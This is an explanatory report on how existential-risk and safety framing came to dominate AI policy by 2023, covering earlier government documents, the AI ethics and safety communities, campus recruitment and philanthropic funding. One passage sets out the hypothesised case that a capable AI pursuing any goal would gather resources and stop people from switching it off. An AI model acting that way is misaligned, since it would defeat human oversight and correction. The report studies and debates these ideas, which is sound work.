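# How existential risk and safety came to lead AI policy debate by 2023, and how critics explained it

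## What is the safety framing, and what was AI policy about before it?

AI policy consists of the laws, standards, official guidance and public spending that governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence. In early 2022 most of it dealt with discrimination by automated systems, privacy, surveillance and jobs. By November 2023 heads of government were asking whether AI could cause a catastrophe or even end humanity, and the British prime minister had called an international summit on the subject. People still disagree about why the agenda changed so quickly, partly because they use a few terms differently.

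An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent world dictatorship would count, even if everyone survived it. People who fear such an outcome from AI mostly worry about future systems that are more capable than humans, pursue goals that conflict with ours and resist correction. *Catastrophic risk* is a looser term for the risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, such as an engineered epidemic. *Present harms* are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and the exploitation of workers.

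*Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. *Longtermism* is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. If humanity survives for a long time, nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to be born, so longtermists consider extinction far worse than the deaths of the people alive when it happens. Effective altruism, longtermism and fear of AI are separate, though critics often treat them as one package. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities without focusing on the far future, and people can want to avoid extinction in their own lifetime without holding any theory about distant generations.

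### A frame and a claim

The *safety framing* presents AI policy as mainly a matter of preventing catastrophe from very capable future systems. Critics often call it the safety narrative. It is distinct from the factual claim that advanced AI could kill everyone. Someone can accept that claim and reject the framing, for instance by putting the chance of disaster at one in a hundred and still thinking that a ministry should focus on police use of face recognition for the next five years. Putting present harms first is also a way of framing AI policy.

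Framing a subject means choosing which problem matters most, and that choice affects which remedies seem natural and who counts as an expert. If the problem is a biased hiring tool, the natural remedies are audits, discrimination law and a right of appeal. If the problem is a future system that nobody can control, the remedies look more like tests of the largest models before release, or *licensing*, a rule that a company needs government permission to develop or release advanced AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that the boundaries of a research field affect which researchers politicians treat as authorities and consult. They contrast two definitions of AI safety. The first covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on racial bias as well as on runaway machines. The second covers only catastrophe from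 future systems, which leaves out the work on bias. They find that many people in the field profess the first definition but act on the second. They argue for the first, partly because it would bring experts on both bias and catastrophe into policy discussions.

The usual names for the two groups are poor, but this report uses them. The *AI ethics community* means the researchers and advocates who put present harms first, and the *AI safety community* means the researchers, funders and advocates who put catastrophic and existential risk first. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that longtermism is an ethical position too, and that someone wrongly arrested because of faulty software has a safety problem. "Near-term" and "long-term" are no better, since bias will be around for decades and loss of control might do serious damage within a decade.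 Bristow and colleagues also regard the picture of two hostile camps as a caricature, because many people fit neither and the two groups support many of the same rules. They say the groups disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and about whether to give priority to the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

### What governments worried about, 2016 to 2022

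Four official documents show what governments meant by the risks of AI before existential risk and safety came to lead the debate. The earliest is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the last months of the Obama presidency that drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses. The report expected automation to affect lower-wage jobs most and to increase wage inequality. It also raised concerns about cybersecurity, weapons that choose their own targets, and biased software in courts, prisons and hiring. Its discussion of safety was mostly about drones, self-driving cars and machines that meet situations their designers never foresaw. Its running example, a cleaning robot that must learn not to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, came from a 2016 technical paper whose first author, Dario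 Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

The EU followed in April 2021 with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of what became the AI Act. It sorted uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Commission wanted to ban unacceptable uses, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and to put conditions on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The accompanying memorandum described the dangers as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission proposed special restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). It proposed to intervene only where there was already a justified concern or where one could reasonably be expected in the near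 future, a test that a catastrophe decades away would be unlikely to meet.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The office started with concerns about medical systems that had proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities, and data collection without consent. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The principles were not binding; the White House hoped instead to persuade technology companies, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *White House Proposes Bill of Rights for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explained. The statement of principles does not mention extinction or general AI. The office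 applied the principles to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, and noted that even quite simple tools can do such harm. Under the safety framing, by contrast, the systems that matter most are *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

So far this fits the account of Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he wrote that until a few years earlier policymakers took AI risk to mean proven risk, and that documents such as an American one of 2016 and a European one of 2021 never mentioned societal collapse in their lists of risks. He attributes the later change to a strategy of the AI companies. He seems right about the Commission's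 memorandum. If the American document is the White House report, he is right only about the lists.

Early in its report, the National Science and Technology Council describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until they far surpass humans, and a dystopian version in which people lose control of their destiny at best and are "extinct at worst". But it concludes that concerns about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

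The Council gave two reasons. First, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that *general AI*, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. Second, it thought government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems already apparent, and to fund some research on the longer term.

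Both reasons were weaker than they looked. Elsewhere the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. The second reason holds only for measures that serve both purposes. Better testing might do so, but checking bail decisions for racial bias does very little about a machine that evades control. Once officials came to believe that general AI might be near, the Council's reasoning would no longer justify leaving it aside.

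Nobody at the time read the report as a victory for the safety framing, but some people concerned about long-term risk welcomed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI, called the result very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the White House had acknowledged the discussion and recommended research. President Obama was less encouraging, telling *Wired* that most people were worrying about losing their jobs to a machine and not about the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes the interview.

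The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which Kayser-Bril leaves out, fits his account worst. It is mainly a plan for growth that aims to make Britain a "global AI superpower". It lists the familiar harms: bias, unfairness and lack of accountability, threats to privacy and human agency, physical and financial damage, and, under security, deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. Yet the government also wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose goals do not match human ones. It conceded that the idea might sound like science fiction, but said that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field.

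The actions that followed were modest. Officials were to set up monitoring of future developments in AI safety within six months and coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government. They were also to work with defence, the security services and leading researchers to anticipate and prevent "catastrophic risks", which the strategy does not define. The last two actions were ninth and tenth in a list of ten on governance, and the UK Government said explicitly that it would focus first on existing systems. Still, it had used these terms in print fourteen months before ChatGPT, and it convened the summit two years after the strategy.

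Officials in at least two capitals, then, knew of the claim that AI could pose an existential risk long before they adopted the safety framing. An explanation of 2023 needs to show why a concern they had ranked near the bottom rose to the top. Explanations that treat existential risk as an idea new to government that year start from a false premise.

### The AI ethics community

The items at the top of those lists owed much to a young research field. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace it to data mining specialists who noticed, over some fifteen years, that systems that learn from past data can treat groups of people unequally even when nobody intends it. The White House report of 2016 borrows an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to catch false names and the model learns that a first name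 that appears only once in the data is probably fake. The rule is useful for the population as a whole, but members of a small ethnic minority with its own naming customs will have rare names because there are few of them, so the website will reject their names more often.

The news organisation ProPublica brought the problem to a wide public in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation of a commercial score that some American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind the score replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races. Both statements can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose one group of 100 people includes 50 who will reoffend, and another group of 100 includes 20. In each group, the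 score flags 80 percent of the reoffenders, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend, an error rate of 20 percent. In the second it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend, an error rate of 5 percent. Unless the predictions are perfect, no adjustment can make all these measures equal while the groups reoffend at different rates. Andrus and colleagues observe that choosing among definitions of fairness is therefore a moral judgment, which helped turn a technical topic into a political one. The White House report cited *Machine Bias* within five months.

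In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries so that dark and light skin were both well represented. The programs did well on average but made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Earlier collections of test photographs had hidden this weakness because most of the faces in them were light-skinned. Campaigners used the result in the debate over police use of face recognition. In 2019, San Francisco barred its city agencies from using the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the market and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite *Gender Shades* as an example of work that clearly aims to prevent harm from AI but that people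 in AI safety often treat as marginal to their field.

By the early 2020s this community had institutions, and people in government listened to it. Andrus and colleagues date its annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now known as FAccT, to 2017. They describe AI safety as a nascent field organised around the prospect of extinction, and it had no independent conference when they wrote in February 2021. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who played a leading part in writing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was a computer scientist known for work on algorithmic fairness. In October 2022, at least in Washington, his was the typical background of an expert on the risks of AI.

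### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The main events of the next twelve months came in this order:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use free of charge.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, which drew over 30,000 signatures by the count of Bristow and colleagues, asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
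- **1 May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made public that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- **16 May 2023:** Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May 2023:** The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
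- **7 June 2023:** The British government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **13 September 2023:** Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
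- **1–2 November 2023:** At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that spoke of possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI.

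## Who developed the argument before 2022, and how did their community grow?

The fear that machines might escape human control is about as old as computing. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), argued in a 1960 essay that a machine will pursue the purpose we gave it, which may not be the purpose we meant. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that as machines grow more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He expected the first ultraintelligent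 machine to be the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

Unlike the argument's earlier proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, made a career of it. In 2000, hoping to speed the arrival of superhuman AI, he co-founded the institute that became MIRI. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless someone worked out beforehand how to make it friendly, and the institute changed its purpose. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave existential risk its academic definition in a 2002 paper. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) then made the argument about AI in the style of analytic philosophy.

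The argument starts from the premise that we can't infer a system's aims from its ability, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still have a worthless aim, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Almost any aim gives a good planner reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the aim while it is off. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the aims we want. If we build one that can outplan us before we solve that problem, we may not get a second try, and everyone could die without any malice on the machine's part.

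The argument depends largely on whether real systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, and on whether people would let them have enough power to win. In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report that ran in the Anchorage Daily News, Paul Edwards said AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity because there were too many humans in the loop, and would be for 20 or 30 years. Edwards is a Stanford fellow who has spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. His objection is largely about timing, so a student who expects to be alive in 2060 could accept it and still worry.

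### From a book to institutions and companies

Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about him in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, he learned from a fellow philosopher that a wealthy donor named Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he hoped the plan could cover his own specialty. The astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype, were among the founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In Berkeley, where MIRI had settled, the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a university centre in 2016 for research on AI that stays under human control.

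The people in these places came from different traditions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came from circles that hoped technology would remake the human species. Rees belonged to an older tradition of scientists who felt responsible for what science had made possible. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) connects the study of existential risk to this older tradition, which runs from the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and the Doomsday Clock to recent books by prominent scientists.

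The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark founded with others in 2014, brought the worry to people who built AI. At its meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, academic and industry researchers discussed the long-term future of AI with people from the institutes. In an open letter from the same time, signatories called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The accompanying research agenda also covered jobs, law and ordinary software reliability, so a researcher could sign the letter without believing in an intelligence explosion. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research.

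Two years later the institute met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The participants drew up 23 principles, including one that efforts to plan for and reduce catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Most of the others dealt with matters such as research culture, privacy and human values. The two meetings made it respectable for a working AI researcher to mention extinction, though they placed it among many other concerns.

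Some readers of the argument concluded that they should build the dangerous AI themselves, and do it carefully. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the decision to the "doomer" canon, which it says also motivated a later attack that the protest group PauseAI condemned. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to make safety central to research on large models.

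In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the philosopher Émile Torres extended this account to DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Two of its three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had moved in the same futurist circles before starting the company. Torres, who spent ten years in those circles and is now among their harshest critics, said that without these ideas we would almost certainly not be talking about general AI now. That goes too far, since companies would have had good commercial reasons to scale up neural networks once they worked. But Torres is right about the founders. When heads of AI companies spoke of extinction in 2023, several were repeating what they or their colleagues had said before they had a product to sell.

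### One epistemic community?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known description of the people around these institutions. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed a tight cluster of people with these interests, well placed but outside the mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, began giving large sums to their causes, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. She remembers asking her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023.

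They contend that overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism, general AI and existential risk, have merged into one *epistemic community*, meaning a community with clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They take the term from the political scientist Hendrik Schopmans, whose *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat* (2022) is about expert frames, the different ways groups of experts define what is wrong with AI when they seek to guide its governance. On this view, officials accept somebody's account of the problem before they choose a policy, and that account largely determines whose evidence they ask for next. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies a similar idea to three groups: those who warn of existential risk, critical scholars who put present harms first, and accelerationists, who regard regulation as a threat to innovation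 and national advantage.

Ahmed and colleagues use qualitative methods to study the community's *epistemic culture*, meaning the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They examine four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

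This approach is good for learning how a group recruits and persuades, but not for judging how sharp its boundaries are, especially as Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore neighbouring communities in depth. They were also not neutral observers of a quarrel between researchers. Their article appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue whose co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that "AI ethics community" was perhaps the right label for the people she worked with.

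### How a conviction becomes expertise

*Web forums and career advice.* Suppose a computer science student comes to believe that preventing extinction is the best thing she can do with her life. An effective altruist careers service such as 80,000 Hours tells her which skills and jobs would help. She posts her ideas on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, or on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Established researchers comment, she revises, and in time she earns a reputation that gets her a job at a laboratory or policy institute. When a ministry then looks for somebody who understands advanced AI, it finds a specialist with a known employer and a body of writing, and consults her on technical questions even though she entered the field for moral reasons.

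When the Alignment Forum launched in 2018, its founders wrote that their first priority was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI, and that the site would also help bring in new researchers (*AI Alignment Forum*). Edwards found that comments on such forums worked as a form of peer review, and that authors revised their text in response. He liked the clear writing but complained that the reviewers came from inside the community, in "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

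Forecasting turns a belief about the future into a number. People who feel that general AI may come soon and end badly estimate when it will arrive, or give a *P(doom)*, their personal probability that advanced AI will turn out disastrously. Surveys and forecasting sites collect these estimates into medians, which can go into a minister's briefing where a feeling could not. The White House cited such a survey in 2016, and in early 2021 Andrus and colleagues described forecasting as a common feature of AI safety research. Hendrix recalled that in 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, went around the room at one of his AI forums and asked the guests for their P(doom). A figure of 10 percent looks the same whether it comes from a detailed model or a hunch, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a record of past extinctions. Still, a number lets others see how far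 they disagree with the person who gave it.

Research papers turn the worry into problems that engineers can work on. The model for this was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the source of the cleaning robot in that year's White House report. Amodei and his co-authors set out five problems, among them how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal and how to supervise it when people cannot check everything it does. The first is the same problem as in the paper-clip story, but the damage is only a broken vase. Researchers can run experiments on such problems, publish at ordinary conferences and develop tests, which a government can fund without taking a view on superintelligence.

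Some papers connect their technical work to the moral aim. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), on software that predicts events, has an appendix called an "X-Risk Sheet", a form on which researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk. The researchers argue there that better forecasts could help political leaders make decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so make people less likely to turn AI into a weapon. Each of these steps is possible, but the paper's experiments test only the forecasting.

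Prize competitions gave people a reason to work on questions they would otherwise never have looked at. In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 for short arguments aimed at policymakers, executives and machine-learning researchers. The same year Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund offered much more. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* promised between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of outside forecasters found informative. The fund was therefore probably looking for more than agreement. But it had still chosen the question, so even a sceptic who entered would spend three months on the arrival of advanced AI rather than on, say, hiring software. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that November, and Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the prizes would probably never be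 paid.

Ahmed and colleagues think the community's influence lasts because its members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that policy leaders have often deferred to an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. An official who asks a company, a university centre and a think tank may get similar answers from people who learned the subject from the same books and forums, and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Shared training does not make these people wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

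### Recruitment at Stanford and elsewhere

The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, had started a freshman class at Stanford on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about machines as intelligent as people. The two later set up the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative with grants from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded much of the field.

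One of the students, Gabriel Mukobi, had been interested in animal welfare and at first found the extinction theory hard to believe. He joined the university's effective altruism club, watched AI improve during 2022, and that summer announced a group called Stanford AI Alignment. He planned to attract a broad group of students and "funnel" the most promising through a pipeline. He wrote that because some people considered the field disreputable, the group would prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". His September email to student lists offered a seminar for course credit and free bubble tea at the introductory session. It mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism or longtermism. By the following summer, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

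Ahmed told Hendrix that she and colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down or leave out a project's link to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosure people expect when a company, such as a tobacco firm, pays for research. Mukobi's email is a mild case, since he hid the movement's name but not the alarming claim. There were also innocent reasons to leave the name out, since a student can study alignment without being an effective altruist. Luby, who found the arguments persuasive, said that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

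Within a year and a half, similar groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech. They taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, and credits much of the growth to deliberate recruitment. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 people named, without prompting, the main influences on their careers. Among their top four, 25 percent listed a university group and 20 percent listed 80,000 Hours. The survey team funded the programmes it was measuring, so the figures may overstate the programmes' influence, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

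The campus groups account for less of what happened in 2023 than the attention they received suggests. Most were under two years old when world leaders met at Bletchley Park, and many of their members had not graduated. The people ministers consulted that year had mostly entered the field during the previous decade, through the institutes, the forums and the companies. The campus groups mainly supplied junior staff for the organisations that grew afterwards.

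### Testing the description

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined safety to safety or ethics to ethics, compared with about 50 percent if they had paired at random.

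The fields are less cleanly divided than the number implies, though. Roytburg and Miller count 51 percent of those authors as mixed, because their papers matched keywords from both fields. Yet the three published figures (83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers) are exactly consistent with every author belonging to one side or the other. Apparently the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than from which side its members are on.

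*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives reason to doubt that everyone on the safety side of the gap between safety and ethics belongs to one group. It reports a search of two large scholarly indexes for work that combined AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 of some 2,800 results and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of the safety engineering long used in aviation and medicine.

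Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search favours that conclusion because it includes "robust", a common word in statistics, which brings in many papers by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They also acknowledge leaving out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints (papers posted without peer review), where much of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe writes. The review therefore does not refute Ahmed and colleagues, but it does show that research on making AI safe was much wider than the community that made the argument about extinction, and that officials who treated that community as the whole field missed most of it.

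The community was also divided. Dafoe (2022), a political scientist who helped found the study of AI governance at Oxford, counted inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism among the extreme risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely through its effects on power and information, without superintelligence. The community disagreed more deeply about whether anyone should build frontier AI. Anthropic's founders thought that careful people should, while Yudkowsky came to think that nobody should. The standard definition of an "epistemic community", which the political scientist Peter Haas gave in 1992, requires a common policy project as well as shared values and methods. The people on the forums and in the institutes qualify under the looser definition of Ahmed and colleagues, but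 they hardly met Haas's before 2023 because they had no agreed policy to bring to governments.

Others define the term differently. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), written at the Cambridge centre, applies it to AI researchers in general, including those who put pressure on their own employers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues for a movement of alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance researchers, all committed to addressing long-term and catastrophic risk. That definition is too broad, because many people do interpretability research to find bugs.

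The charge of insularity has held up better than the claim of unity, and people close to the field now make that charge themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* objects to career advisers steering newcomers into a few approved causes, and urges most newcomers to keep the ambitions they arrived with. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that people who have never posted on the forums can check the work.

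## What did philanthropic money pay for, and how much does it explain?

The institutes, forums and campus groups earned almost nothing, and most of their money came from a few people who got rich in technology or cryptocurrency. The steadiest donor was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna finance it, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. AI was one of Open Philanthropy's many causes, and in early 2019 the organization was still giving less to AI each year than to global health or scientific research.

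Jaan Tallinn has given tens of millions of dollars, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other subjects. After FTX went bankrupt that November, some groups never received the money they were counting on.

The biggest single gift went to the Future of Life Institute. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a holding of the meme coin Shiba Inu, which the institute valued at about $665 million. The gift made the institute one of the richest organisations in the field when it published its pause letter in March 2023, though an open letter costs very little to publish.

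### What the grants bought

Open Philanthropy publicly explained many of its grants, so its spending is the easiest to examine. The table lists its main grants up to October 2023 to the recipients critics mention most, with amounts that it or Good Ventures published.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | General support over three years, with a board seat for the funder |
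| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch of the think tank |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support |
| First technology policy fellows (later the Horizon fellowship) | 2022 | $2.87 million | Training and placements in Washington |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5.16 million | General support |
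| Center for AI Safety | 2023 | $4.03 million | General support |
| RAND Corporation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, a graduate school, China studies and a research fund |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1.87 million | Final grant |

These grants total about $176 million in under seven years, and more than half of it went to CSET. Published figures for some grants differ. CSET put its main 2021 grant at $42 million, but Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* puts it at $38.92 million, and Good Ventures lists the $8 million separately. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reports $10 million for RAND's biosecurity work,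 while Open Philanthropy reports $14 million.

The OpenAI grant mainly bought access. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, later told Politico that the grant was to support work on AI safety. That is only partly right, since the money was general support for a laboratory that then spent most of its effort making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons also included raising the profile and legitimacy of work on AI risk, and helping to shape policy discussions "if and when" very powerful AI seemed likely to arrive soon.

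The grant to CSET was meant to give the government better advice on AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse. The funder expected more demands for government action if AI kept improving, and wanted well-informed advisers in place by then. But it also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to premature, harmful regulation. That concern makes it unlikely that the funder was trying to frighten Congress in 2019. Much of CSET's work was to be on other countries' technology, so its $102 million should not count as money spent on warning about extinction.

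The grant most closely linked to a public event of 2023 went to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5.16 million in November 2022, and the following May the center organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The money paid the staff who collected the signatures. But the statement would have attracted little notice without Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies, whose standing did not come from the grant. Five months after the statement, the funder made what it called an exit grant to the center, which would be odd if the center were the centrepiece of a publicity campaign.

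### The fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy also paid for a fellowship to place specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and invited applications in 2021. Fellows in Congress would research technology policy, brief members and help draft legislation. According to Open Philanthropy's list, two of the first 15 fellows went to Congress, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits. Several of the 15 worked on pandemics.

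Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme and in 2022 turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible host offices until a fellow and an office choose each other. Horizon pays most fellows a base salary of $105,000 for a year or two, and the host office decides what they work on.

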